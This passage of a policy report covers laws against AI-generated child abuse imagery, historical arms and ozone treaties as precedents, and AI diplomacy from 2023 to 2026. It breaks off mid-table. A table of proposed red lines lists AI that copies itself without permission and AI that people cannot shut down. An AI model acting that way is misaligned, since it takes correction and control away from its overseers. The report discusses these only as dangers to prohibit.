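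Making CSAM is a crime in Britain whatever the reason, so a developer that tested whether its model could produce the material risked committing the offence it wanted to prevent. AISI says most companies relied on indirect and imperfect methods instead. A measure introduced in November 2025 is meant to let the government authorise a small number of developers and charities to test models directly under strict conditions, with rules to stop images leaking and to protect the researchers' wellbeing. It does not require anyone to test. Bans on other dangerous AI capabilities are likely to face the same problem, since checking that a system cannot do something usually means trying to make it do so.

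AISI and Thorn, a US child-safety organisation, have published a protocol for developers and model-hosting websites on what to do with the results of such tests. It recommends that developers reduce the risk that people can prompt or adapt a model to produce CSAM, and that hosting sites monitor misuse, control access and have a process for responding. It also describes reliable detection of CSAM in training data and outputs as an unsolved technical problem. The protocol is voluntary, so its main legal effect may be indirect. A European regulator could use it as evidence when deciding what counts as the state of the art.

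The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal rule.

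This helps victims whose pictures are spreading, but it places no duty on the company whose AI made them unless that company also runs the platform, as in Grok's case. The Act also doesn't cover images of children who do not exist, because they show no identifiable person. For those images, prosecutors would have to use the PROTECT Act's offences, which are subject to the constitutional limits on prosecuting private possession that a Wisconsin judge applied in 2025.

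EFF and other digital-rights groups also warned that people would use the 48-hour rule to get lawful material removed. The EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content requires an order from a public authority, whereas the American law requires only a private person's request. The American law also protects platforms from lawsuits if they remove too much in good faith, so they have little reason to check requests carefully.

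### Operation Cumberland

Police have already run into the differences between national laws. In November 2024, Danish police arrested a man who made AI-generated CSAM and distributed it on a website he ran. Users from around the world paid a token amount for a password. Denmark then led Operation Cumberland with police from 18 other countries and support from Europol. Most of the arrests took place on 26 February 2025. Europol initially reported 273 suspects identified, 33 houses searched and 25 people arrested.

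Europol called the case exceptionally challenging for investigators, especially because of the lack of national laws on these crimes. Because all the images on the website were fully artificial, a subscriber could be committing a serious offence in one country and possibly none in another. Police must suspect a crime under their own law before they can search a house. These legal differences don't fully explain the gap between 273 suspects and 25 arrests, since Europol expected more arrests to follow.

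The committees for the two European treaties interpret them as covering synthetic images, but IWF reports that AI-generated CSAM is not illegal in every EU member state. The EU's revised directive on child sexual abuse would close this gap. According to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), published on 2 December, the directive still needs formal adoption before member states can begin to write it into their own laws. For now, the EU has a uniform ban on supplying the systems, but criminal laws on the images differ between countries.

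### Why open-weight models are hard to cover

The AI Act exempts many AI systems released under open-source licences, but the exemption does not cover banned practices, so developers of open-weight models have to consider the new rule. Complying is harder for them than for a company that runs a model on its own servers, which can add a filter, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Developers can do none of this for copies that people have already downloaded.

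The regulation partly allows for this. Corrective measures need only be reasonable for the system concerned, given how the provider released it, and the recital gives open-source release as an example. Most of an open-weight developer's duty therefore applies before release, when the developer can clean the training data and test the model's outputs.

Developers have done a poor job of keeping abuse images out of training data. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed that LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to billions of images, included links to more than 1,000 images of child abuse. Developers had already used parts of the dataset to train open image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in 2024. Runway, which hosted the official copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, removed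 it that August, but other copies stayed online. Cleaning the dataset helped only with future models, because people already had the older ones.

Even a carefully trained model may not stay safe, because people can adapt open image generators to new subjects. IWF says this takes minimal technical skill or money. AISI concludes that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

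How far the ban applies to open-weight developers depends largely on what the EU means by "significant technical modification". If retraining a model on a small set of pictures counts as significant, the original developer is not responsible for the result, and the ban will seldom apply to open-weight developers whose unmodified models are safe. If such retraining is considered too easy to count, developers of open image generators may be unable to comply, since whoever retrains the model can also remove its safeguards. The Commission's final guidelines could settle this, and they will probably matter more for open-weight models than any fine.

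Sites such as Hugging Face are the most practical remaining point of control because they are few, are run by known companies, and can remove models that users have adapted for abuse, much as hosting companies remove illegal images after a hotline notifies them. A similar system for models would need someone to assess each reported file, often by running the model to find out what it can produce. In Britain, running the model would require the kind of authorisation the government is preparing for developers. Removal also would not affect copies that people had already downloaded or shared privately. To find those, police would have to search individual computers, as they do now for the images themselves.

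## Treaties that began narrow: nuclear tests, ozone and blinding lasers

Supporters of starting an AI agreement with a ban that everyone accepts expect it to lead to agreement on harder subjects. The UN cybercrime convention is too new to show whether this happens, but three older treaties also began with the part that governments could agree on. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests, and a full ban is still not in force. The ozone treaty of 1987 covered eight chemicals at first and now covers nearly a hundred. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has not widened, and the forum that produced it has discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing on a binding rule.

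### The 1963 test ban and what it left out

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958 but could not agree on inspections. Other countries could detect a test in the atmosphere from its fallout, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake on the instruments of the time, and only a visit to the site could show which it was. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union, which suspected that inspectors would spy, offered no more than three.

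The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed in Moscow in August 1963 bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests, which were the hardest to verify, as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country. The treaty has no inspectors and bans only the tests that each side could detect without the other's permission.

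The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty may have made a ban on all nuclear tests harder to achieve. Public protest had been mainly about fallout, most of which the treaty eliminated. President Kennedy also won the support of his military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground testing. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground, most of them after 1963. France and China did not join the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

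The next limit came in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty then stalled in the US Senate over suspicions of Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later the Senate approved the treaty with stronger inspection rules. The joint measurements helped, though the Cold War was also ending.

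### Did the partial ban lead to the later treaties?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, mentions the 1963 test ban in its preamble. The test ban probably helped, because it showed that Washington and Moscow could reach an agreement and keep it, and it denied its non-nuclear members the easiest way to test a first bomb. But the superpowers might well have written the 1968 treaty anyway, since Ireland had won UN support for a non-proliferation agreement in 1961 and China's first bomb in 1964 gave them both a new reason to want one.

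The comprehensive test ban is more clearly linked to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty had an initial term of 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. The states without nuclear weapons agreed to make it permanent as part of a package that called for a complete test ban by 1996. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, an article for a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, notes that the test-ban talks made serious progress only after that extension.

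Members of the 1963 treaty had tried a more direct route in January 1991, when they held a conference to amend the partial ban into a full one. An amendment needed a majority of all members, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, so American and British opposition was enough to block it.

The body that negotiated the comprehensive ban worked by consensus, which allowed India to block the text in August 1996. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. However, the treaty takes effect only when 44 listed countries, all of which had nuclear reactors, have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 188 countries have signed and 179 have ratified. Ratifications are still missing from nine of the 44: the United States,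 China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents argued that it would hamper the modernisation of American weapons and that rivals could cheat undetected. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The ban has still had an effect. North Korea is the only country to have tested a nuclear weapon this century, most recently in 2017. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, reports that the monitoring network works better than its designers expected. It also describes a serious gap, because inspectors can't visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force, and a very small explosion might escape detection. The United States alleged this year that China conducted such a test in June 2020, but the available seismic data are inconclusive. China and Russia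 deny testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Governments are still arguing about small underground explosions, a problem they set aside in 1963.

### How eight ozone chemicals became nearly a hundred

In the first ozone agreement, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, members promised to do research, share information and meet again. The convention restricted no chemicals, but it let members add binding protocols. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

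The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It covered five CFCs, used in refrigeration, foams and aerosols, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Rich countries had to halve their use of the CFCs by the end of the 1990s and freeze their use of halons. Negotiators signed the protocol before there was firm proof that these chemicals caused the Antarctic ozone loss.

The parties had agreed in the text how to tighten the limits:

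1. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years.
2. The parties can then adjust the limits on chemicals already on the list. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of both rich and developing countries. (The 1987 text instead required the two-thirds to account for at least half of the parties' consumption.)
3. An adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, with no new ratification.
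4. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

In 1990 the parties used this procedure to turn the 50 percent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. They have never needed to vote, though the possibility of losing a vote may have made stubborn governments more willing to compromise.

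The Montreal Protocol banned imports of the listed chemicals from countries outside it, and later banned exports to them. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers in member countries, and would lose more of them as more countries joined. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), treats this threat as the main reason membership became universal. The parties rarely had to carry it out.

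The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but India and China stayed out at first because replacing ozone-depleting chemicals would cost them more than they expected to gain. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay the extra costs of switching, and both countries joined the treaty soon afterwards. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. The fund has received more than $4 billion.

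The protocol later moved beyond its original purpose. Industry had replaced CFCs partly with HFCs, which do not damage ozone but do warm the climate. In 2016 the parties added HFCs to the list through an amendment agreed at Kigali, Rwanda. Of the three histories, this one best supports the first-clause idea, because an agreement on one danger grew to cover part of another. But HFCs came from the same industry as CFCs, and the same officials dealt with them using the same fund. The parties did not go on to regulate carbon dioxide. Diplomats instead copied the combination of a framework convention and a later protocol for climate change, in 1992 and 1997, with much poorer results.

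Some of the Montreal Protocol's success came from circumstances outside the treaty's design. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. The United States had already banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Scientists could also measure CFCs in the air. When they reported in 2018 that emissions of a banned CFC had risen, they could trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. No comparable instrument would detect copies of a banned file on private computers.

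### Why governments could ban blinding lasers in 1995

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1980 and, like the Vienna Convention, lets its members add protocols. It began with three, covering incendiary weapons, mines and booby traps, and fragments that X-rays cannot detect. In the 1980s, Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for a ban on lasers that blind soldiers, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took up the cause.

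The convention's members adopted Protocol IV in Vienna in October 1995, when blinding lasers were close to use. A Chinese company was advertising one for export, and the United States had several in development. The United States opposed a ban until the Pentagon changed its policy shortly before the conference. No army is known to have blinded soldiers with these weapons on a large scale.

The protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, and forbids members to transfer them to anyone. Range-finders, target markers and lasers that destroy an enemy's sensors remain legal, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. The protocol therefore left armed forces with nearly every use of lasers except deliberate permanent blinding, which few of them valued.

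The security analyst Paul Scharre explained why the wording worked in *Army of None* (2018), excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. A limit on a laser's power would have become outdated as the technology changed, but a rule about the designer's purpose did not. Scharre also found that simple bans on a whole weapon have lasted better than complicated rules about its use, and that a ban can be easier before armies know how useful the weapon is. A weakness of a rule about purpose is that outsiders find it hard to prove what a weapon was designed to do, and the protocol has no inspections.

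### The talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, the same convention has been the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Its members have not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva for their seventh review conference from 16 November 2026. The UN secretary-general had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a binding agreement on AI weapons. On 29 October, a General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty.

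| Proposal | Time allowed | Intended result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | To 2027 | A draft protocol |
| The Peruvian diplomat who chaired the relevant committee | To 2028 | A draft protocol |
| United States | Five years | Voluntary guidelines |
| Adopted on 21 November | To 2028 | An "international instrument", binding or not |

Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the compromise emerged at 4:30 on Saturday morning, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). A group of government experts will draft the instrument over the next two years, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that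 supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a "significant step forward" (release reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ministry has a point, since members had never before given the experts a date by which governments must settle the legal form. But the United States and Russia can still refuse a binding rule in 2028, as they could in November.

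Many critics blame the consensus rule, which lets any one of the 128 members block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The same rule applied in 1995, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The greater difference is that the military powers expect autonomous weapons to help them win wars, and armed drones that attack without human approval may already be in use in some places. A ban would also be much harder to define, because armies already automate many steps between finding a target and firing at it.

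States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. They did this for landmines, signing a complete ban in 1997 after the convention's members had agreed only on weak restrictions the year before. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that ban. An agreement on autonomous weapons, or on any limit to advanced AI, would leave out most of the leading developers if those three did not join.

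### Does high compliance mean that a treaty achieved much?

Nearly every member of the laser protocol obeys it. Many scholars in the early 1990s found records like this reassuring. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties, and that violations come mostly from unclear wording, lack of money or skill, and the time it takes to make changes. They thought the remedy was usually help and discussion rather than punishment.

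In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that states generally comply with treaties but rejected the conclusion that enforcement matters little. States choose which treaties to write and join. If they mostly agree to do what they would have done anyway, they will comply without enforcement, and this does not show how they would treat a demanding treaty. The paper measures a treaty's "depth" by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it.

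Deeper treaties also need stronger enforcement. Suppose each state loses 1 unit a year by obeying a treaty and gains 3 from the others' compliance, for a net gain of 2. A state that cheats for a year saves 1 but loses 2 if the others respond by suspending the treaty for a year, so the threat of suspension is enough to deter it. Now suppose that under a deeper treaty each state loses 10 by obeying and gains 13. The net gain rises to 3, but a state that cheats for a year now saves 10 and loses only 3 for each year of suspension. The others would have to suspend the treaty for four years to make cheating unprofitable, and they would give up their own gains for all that time.

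If this is right, a successful ban on something nobody wants is weak evidence that the same states could keep to a limit on something they do want. The laser protocol fits the argument well, and the 1963 treaty fits it in part, since the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. Even the ozone treaty seemed to change little at first. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997) that the early cuts in CFCs were consistent with what countries would have done voluntarily, as many had reduced emissions before the protocol took effect.

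Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. The best-known attempt concerns governments that promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that these governments kept the promise. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of the apparent effect came from which governments chose to make it, and Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered the same year that an effect remained after they compared similar countries. The promise probably changed behaviour, but by less than the governments' record of compliance suggests.

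A shallow treaty can also do good. The 1963 nuclear test ban greatly reduced fallout even though it didn't slow the arms race. Such a treaty may also require much more of other countries than of those that wrote it. Most rich countries had to change little to comply with the ban on CSAM, but many other countries had to write their first laws against it.

The Chayeses' strongest reply is that treaty members can start with something easy, learn, and then agree to more. The Montreal Protocol did become deep within five years, but its members relied on enforcement as well as help. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production, the other parties restricted its exports and foreign donors paid to close its factories. Production stopped at the end of 2000.

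Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in a second paper, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), that a few states that want deep cooperation should agree on it first and admit others as those become willing. A ban that everyone supports instead starts with all the members but little depth. Starting with a small group is harder for AI because the United States and China would both have to be in it, and it is not clear that either is willing.

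### The rules that let a treaty widen

| | Nuclear tests (1963) | Ozone (1987) | Conventional weapons (1980) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can block stricter rules? | Any of three named states | No single state, for listed chemicals | Any member |
| Do stricter rules bind everyone? | Yes, once ratified by a majority that includes those three | Yes, for listed chemicals | No, only states that accept a protocol |
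| Is there a regular scientific review? | No | Yes, at least every four years | No |
| Does staying out cost anything? | No | Yes, lost trade | No |
| Is there money for poorer members? | No | Yes, since 1990 | Not for giving up weapons |

The ozone treaty's voting rule, fund and scientific reviews depended on one another. Governments probably accepted majority voting because it applied only to chemicals they had already agreed to limit, and because the fund protected developing countries from costs they could not afford. The scientific reviews gave the parties a reason to meet and a common set of facts. Without these, the right to vote would have been of little use.

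The division between adjustment and amendment is the easiest part to copy. An AI agreement could let members tighten the tests for a listed danger by a large majority, but require ratification to add a new danger. The UN cybercrime convention has only the ratification rule. That may reassure a government worried about Russia's list of additions, but not one that wants to move quickly.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rule is harder to copy. It worked because countries outside the protocol needed something from its members. Countries that join a ban on abuse material have nothing comparable to withhold. But a few countries make the chips used to train large AI models, and they could refuse to sell them to states that stayed out of an agreement.

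A fixed term, like the one the Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had, is another possible source of pressure. It gave states without nuclear weapons leverage in 1995, which they lost once they had made the treaty permanent. An expiry date would create little pressure in an agreement that only banned CSAM, because no government could credibly threaten to let the ban lapse. It would help only if the agreement also provided something that the major powers wanted to keep.

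## Prohibitions in AI diplomacy, 2023 to 2026

No AI treaty yet forbids a particular use of the technology. Since 2023 governments have held four summits, opened one convention for signature and issued many declarations, most of them about testing, sharing information and access to AI. The ban best established in law, on AI-generated CSAM, rests on older treaties about cybercrime and child abuse. Diplomats who work on AI have mostly treated child safety as one subject among several rather than a first step towards other bans.

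### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, the British government published a joint statement against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to Newsio (2023), the statement had 27 signatories, including the governments of the United States, Germany and South Korea, the social networks TikTok and Snapchat, and Stability AI, which makes image generators. The summit did not build on this statement. In the Bletchley declaration, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promised joint research on the risks, but they did not agree to any bans.

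The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to a red line. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. However, each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

At the Paris summit of February 2025, 58 countries signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). China and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain said the text was too vague about global governance and national security, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris against excessive regulation. Campaigners hoped that governments would endorse some first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The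 campaigners' account of their progress mentions a workshop they held there, but no endorsement.

The official names show how the emphasis moved. Bletchley hosted a "safety" summit, Paris an "action" summit and New Delhi an "impact" summit.

### A treaty that leaves bans to its members

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding treaty on AI, for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Article 16 requires each member to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government therefore decides what to ban, if anything. One member could ban face recognition in public places while another used it widely there, and both could be complying.

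The convention mainly covers public authorities, and members choose how to deal with private companies. It exempts national defence, and members may also exempt national security. Article 18 requires members to take account of children's needs and vulnerabilities, but the convention has no rule on CSAM.

The same organisation wrote the Lanzarote Convention, which lists acts that its members must punish. The difference arises partly because governments had already outlawed most of those acts but had no comparable list for AI. It also suggests that a treaty covering all of AI is likely to contain duties to consider and assess, because governments agree on little else across so broad a subject.

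### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to match it.

In November 2024, the United States and China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Campaigners often cite this statement as proof that rivals can agree on red lines. It is good evidence that they can agree on wording, but the wording is narrower than these campaigners suggest. It covers only the decision to use the weapons and does not rule out AI in the systems that warn of an attack, choose targets or advise a president who has minutes to respond. The statement is also not a treaty and provides for no checks on compliance. Neither government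 is known to have planned to hand the decision to a machine, so the agreement has little depth in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms.

The two governments reached agreement because each had an obvious interest in the other not launching by mistake, not because they shared a moral cause such as child safety.

### The campaign for red lines

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The signatories ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are in operation and backed by strong enforcement.

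The campaign gives ten examples but does not formally endorse any of them. For some, it points to an earlier agreement:

| Proposed red line | Earlier agreement the campaign cites | Limits of that agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI control of nuclear launches | The 2024 US and Chinese statement | Two countries; not binding |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics | 193 states, but the United States was not then a member; not binding |
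| AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction | The biological and chemical weapons conventions | Binding, but written about weapons rather than AI models |
| AI that copies or greatly improves itself without permission | A 2024 statement by Chinese and Western scientists | No governments |
| AI that people cannot shut down | The Universal Guidelines for AI (2018) | Experts and civil-society groups only |
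| AI that generates CSAM or manipulates children | None | |
| Autonomous weapons; AI that poses as human; mass manipulation; uncontrolled cyberattack agents | None | |

The campaign cites no precedent for the ban on AI-generated CSAM, although the committees for two European treaties hold that existing law already covers such material. Child safety is one item on a list that mixes agreed crimes with very contested ideas. The items also differ greatly in whether anyone could check compliance.

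The campaign reports that its six workshops independently raised the same six subjects: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is mildly encouraging, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are more likely than most officials to want them, and agreeing on subjects is much easier than agreeing on wording. The campaign also overstates its political support by naming Pope Francis, who died five months before the launch, and Vance among the leaders who have backed binding international guardrails.

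Its plan for 2026 had several steps, and most have not happened:

- **A brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI.** The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies. The panel plans short papers on the environment, child safety and how well governance tools work, but none on red lines.
- **A list of red lines from the Geneva dialogue in July.** The co-chairs' summary names four areas of agreement, and none is a ban.
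- **A UN resolution or a ministerial statement that opens treaty negotiations by the end of the year.** Nine governments signed a declaration in Paris in November, but it does not open negotiations.

With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached the agreement the campaign wanted. The campaign has had more success in spreading the phrase "red lines". On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

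### Child safety at Evian and Geneva

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026 and issued nine declarations, one of which called for a safer digital space for minors. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists its main commitments, including AI suited to the user's age, coordinated measures against AI-generated CSAM and compatible rules in place of separate national ones. The leaders also asked chatbot providers to turn on safety settings for children by default and to use age checks, according to an extract in New Kerala (2026).

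The Evian text matters mainly because the United States accepted it. Coordination will still be difficult, because Germany, Japan and the United States all limit how far their laws cover images of children who do not exist. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's scheme for developers of advanced AI, though officials had updated its reporting framework in May. Child safety was evidently easier to agree on than rules for advanced AI, but agreeing on it at Evian did not lead to agreement on those rules.

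Three weeks later, on 6 and 7 July, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Miami Herald reported that the organisers did not intend it to produce a treaty.

In his opening speech at the first Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, UN secretary-general António Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Under red lines, he said that AI must never strip away dignity and that humans must make the final decision in justice, healthcare and policing. He separately demanded a legal ban on autonomous weapons. He did not propose a red line on what the most capable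 models can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

Guterres dealt with children under safety rather than red lines. He called for an "AI Child Safety Pledge" with three rules for any system a child can reach:

1. Companies should not release it without safety tests designed for children and independent oversight.
2. Companies should not allow their AI to generate sexual images of children, and must detect, report and remove such images.
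3. A system must stop when a child shows signs of distress and connect the child to human support.

The pledge was a request, and the UN text names no signatories. The second rule is stricter in one way than the EU's ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, because UN Secretary-General António Guterres made no exception for companies that have taken reasonable precautions.

The next day France, Spain and Kenya launched the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) lists 18 member states, ten of them in the EU, and says the pledge will be part of the coalition's work. Neither the United States nor China is a member.

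The coalition starts from the Convention on the Rights of the Child, according to UN News' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026). Campaigners like this approach because it needs no new law. Before the Geneva meeting, Save the Children published demands from several groups, including proof of safety before release. The groups argued that governments had already accepted the underlying duties when they joined the convention. But the United States never joined it. The convention's Optional Protocol on the sale of children would have been a narrower basis, but both the United States and China already accept it.

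At the General Assembly in September, the coalition published an action plan for 2026 and 2027 that includes common standards for judging how AI affects children, access for outside researchers to developers' models, and a joint response to AI-generated CSAM. According to *딥페이크서 아이들 지키자"⋯유엔서 '아동용 AI 출시 전 점검' 논의* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report, the plan would in the long term require approval before release for AI services that claim to benefit children. Outside access and approval before release are also among the main measures that people worried about catastrophic risks want for the strongest models. The plan is the best evidence from 2026 that child safety could serve as a template, but so far it is only a plan by about twenty governments, none of which hosts the leading American or Chinese developers.

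### Talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI when they met in May 2026 and agreed to hold talks. By late September, the United States and China had held their first AI dialogue under Trump, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Biden administration officials had held an earlier one with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

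On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Three days later, during Xi's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to China's account of the meeting, Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

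These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Trump objects to an international body with power over American companies, and a telephone line to Beijing gives no one that power.

In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. This goes a little further than the 2024 agreement, which was limited to nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Only weeks earlier, the United States had voted at the UN against negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, so it evidently does not see the Shenzhen promise as a step towards one.

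The closest AI diplomacy has come to widening a narrow agreement is the move from nuclear decisions in 2024 to military decisions in 2026. That process began with a danger that each government feared from the other. CSAM is a different kind of starting point, because both governments outlaw it but it gives neither a reason to worry about the other's models.

An incident channel also needs a shared definition of an incident. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for one at a Security Council meeting on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). At the same meeting, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In Xinhua's account, none of the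 four experts and executives who spoke suggested starting with child safety.

### What the main governments want

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it a year earlier, and Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to develop AI together. The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea are not members. In June, the United States had led 34 other countries in a joint statement in favour of growth through AI. Neither group is mainly concerned with prohibitions. Each is larger than any group of governments that has signed a text on the dangers of advanced AI since the Paris summit in 2025.

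Developing countries mostly want access to AI. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most others put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds that the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. These priorities are reasonable for governments with little computing power and no leading developers. A ban on a capability that only a few foreign companies can build would require little of them, but it would not bring them doctors, teachers or data centres. The ozone treaty attracted such countries with a fund. Guterres has promised to propose a global fund for AI skills and computing power, but he has not linked it to accepting any ban.

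The European Union has the most bans in its own law. In Geneva it called for independent scientific evidence and warned against a race to the bottom. Its statement also stressed human rights, unlike the Group of 77's.

**The United States** prefers voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The government has also resisted red lines that companies set for themselves. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million defence contract. In June a presidential memorandum ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

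China supports human control in principle and wants institutions in which it has a leading role. In the cybercrime talks, it has asked for a ban on spreading false information with AI, which most democracies would reject.

The overlap between these positions is small, as the signatures show:

| Text | United States | China | EU members | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
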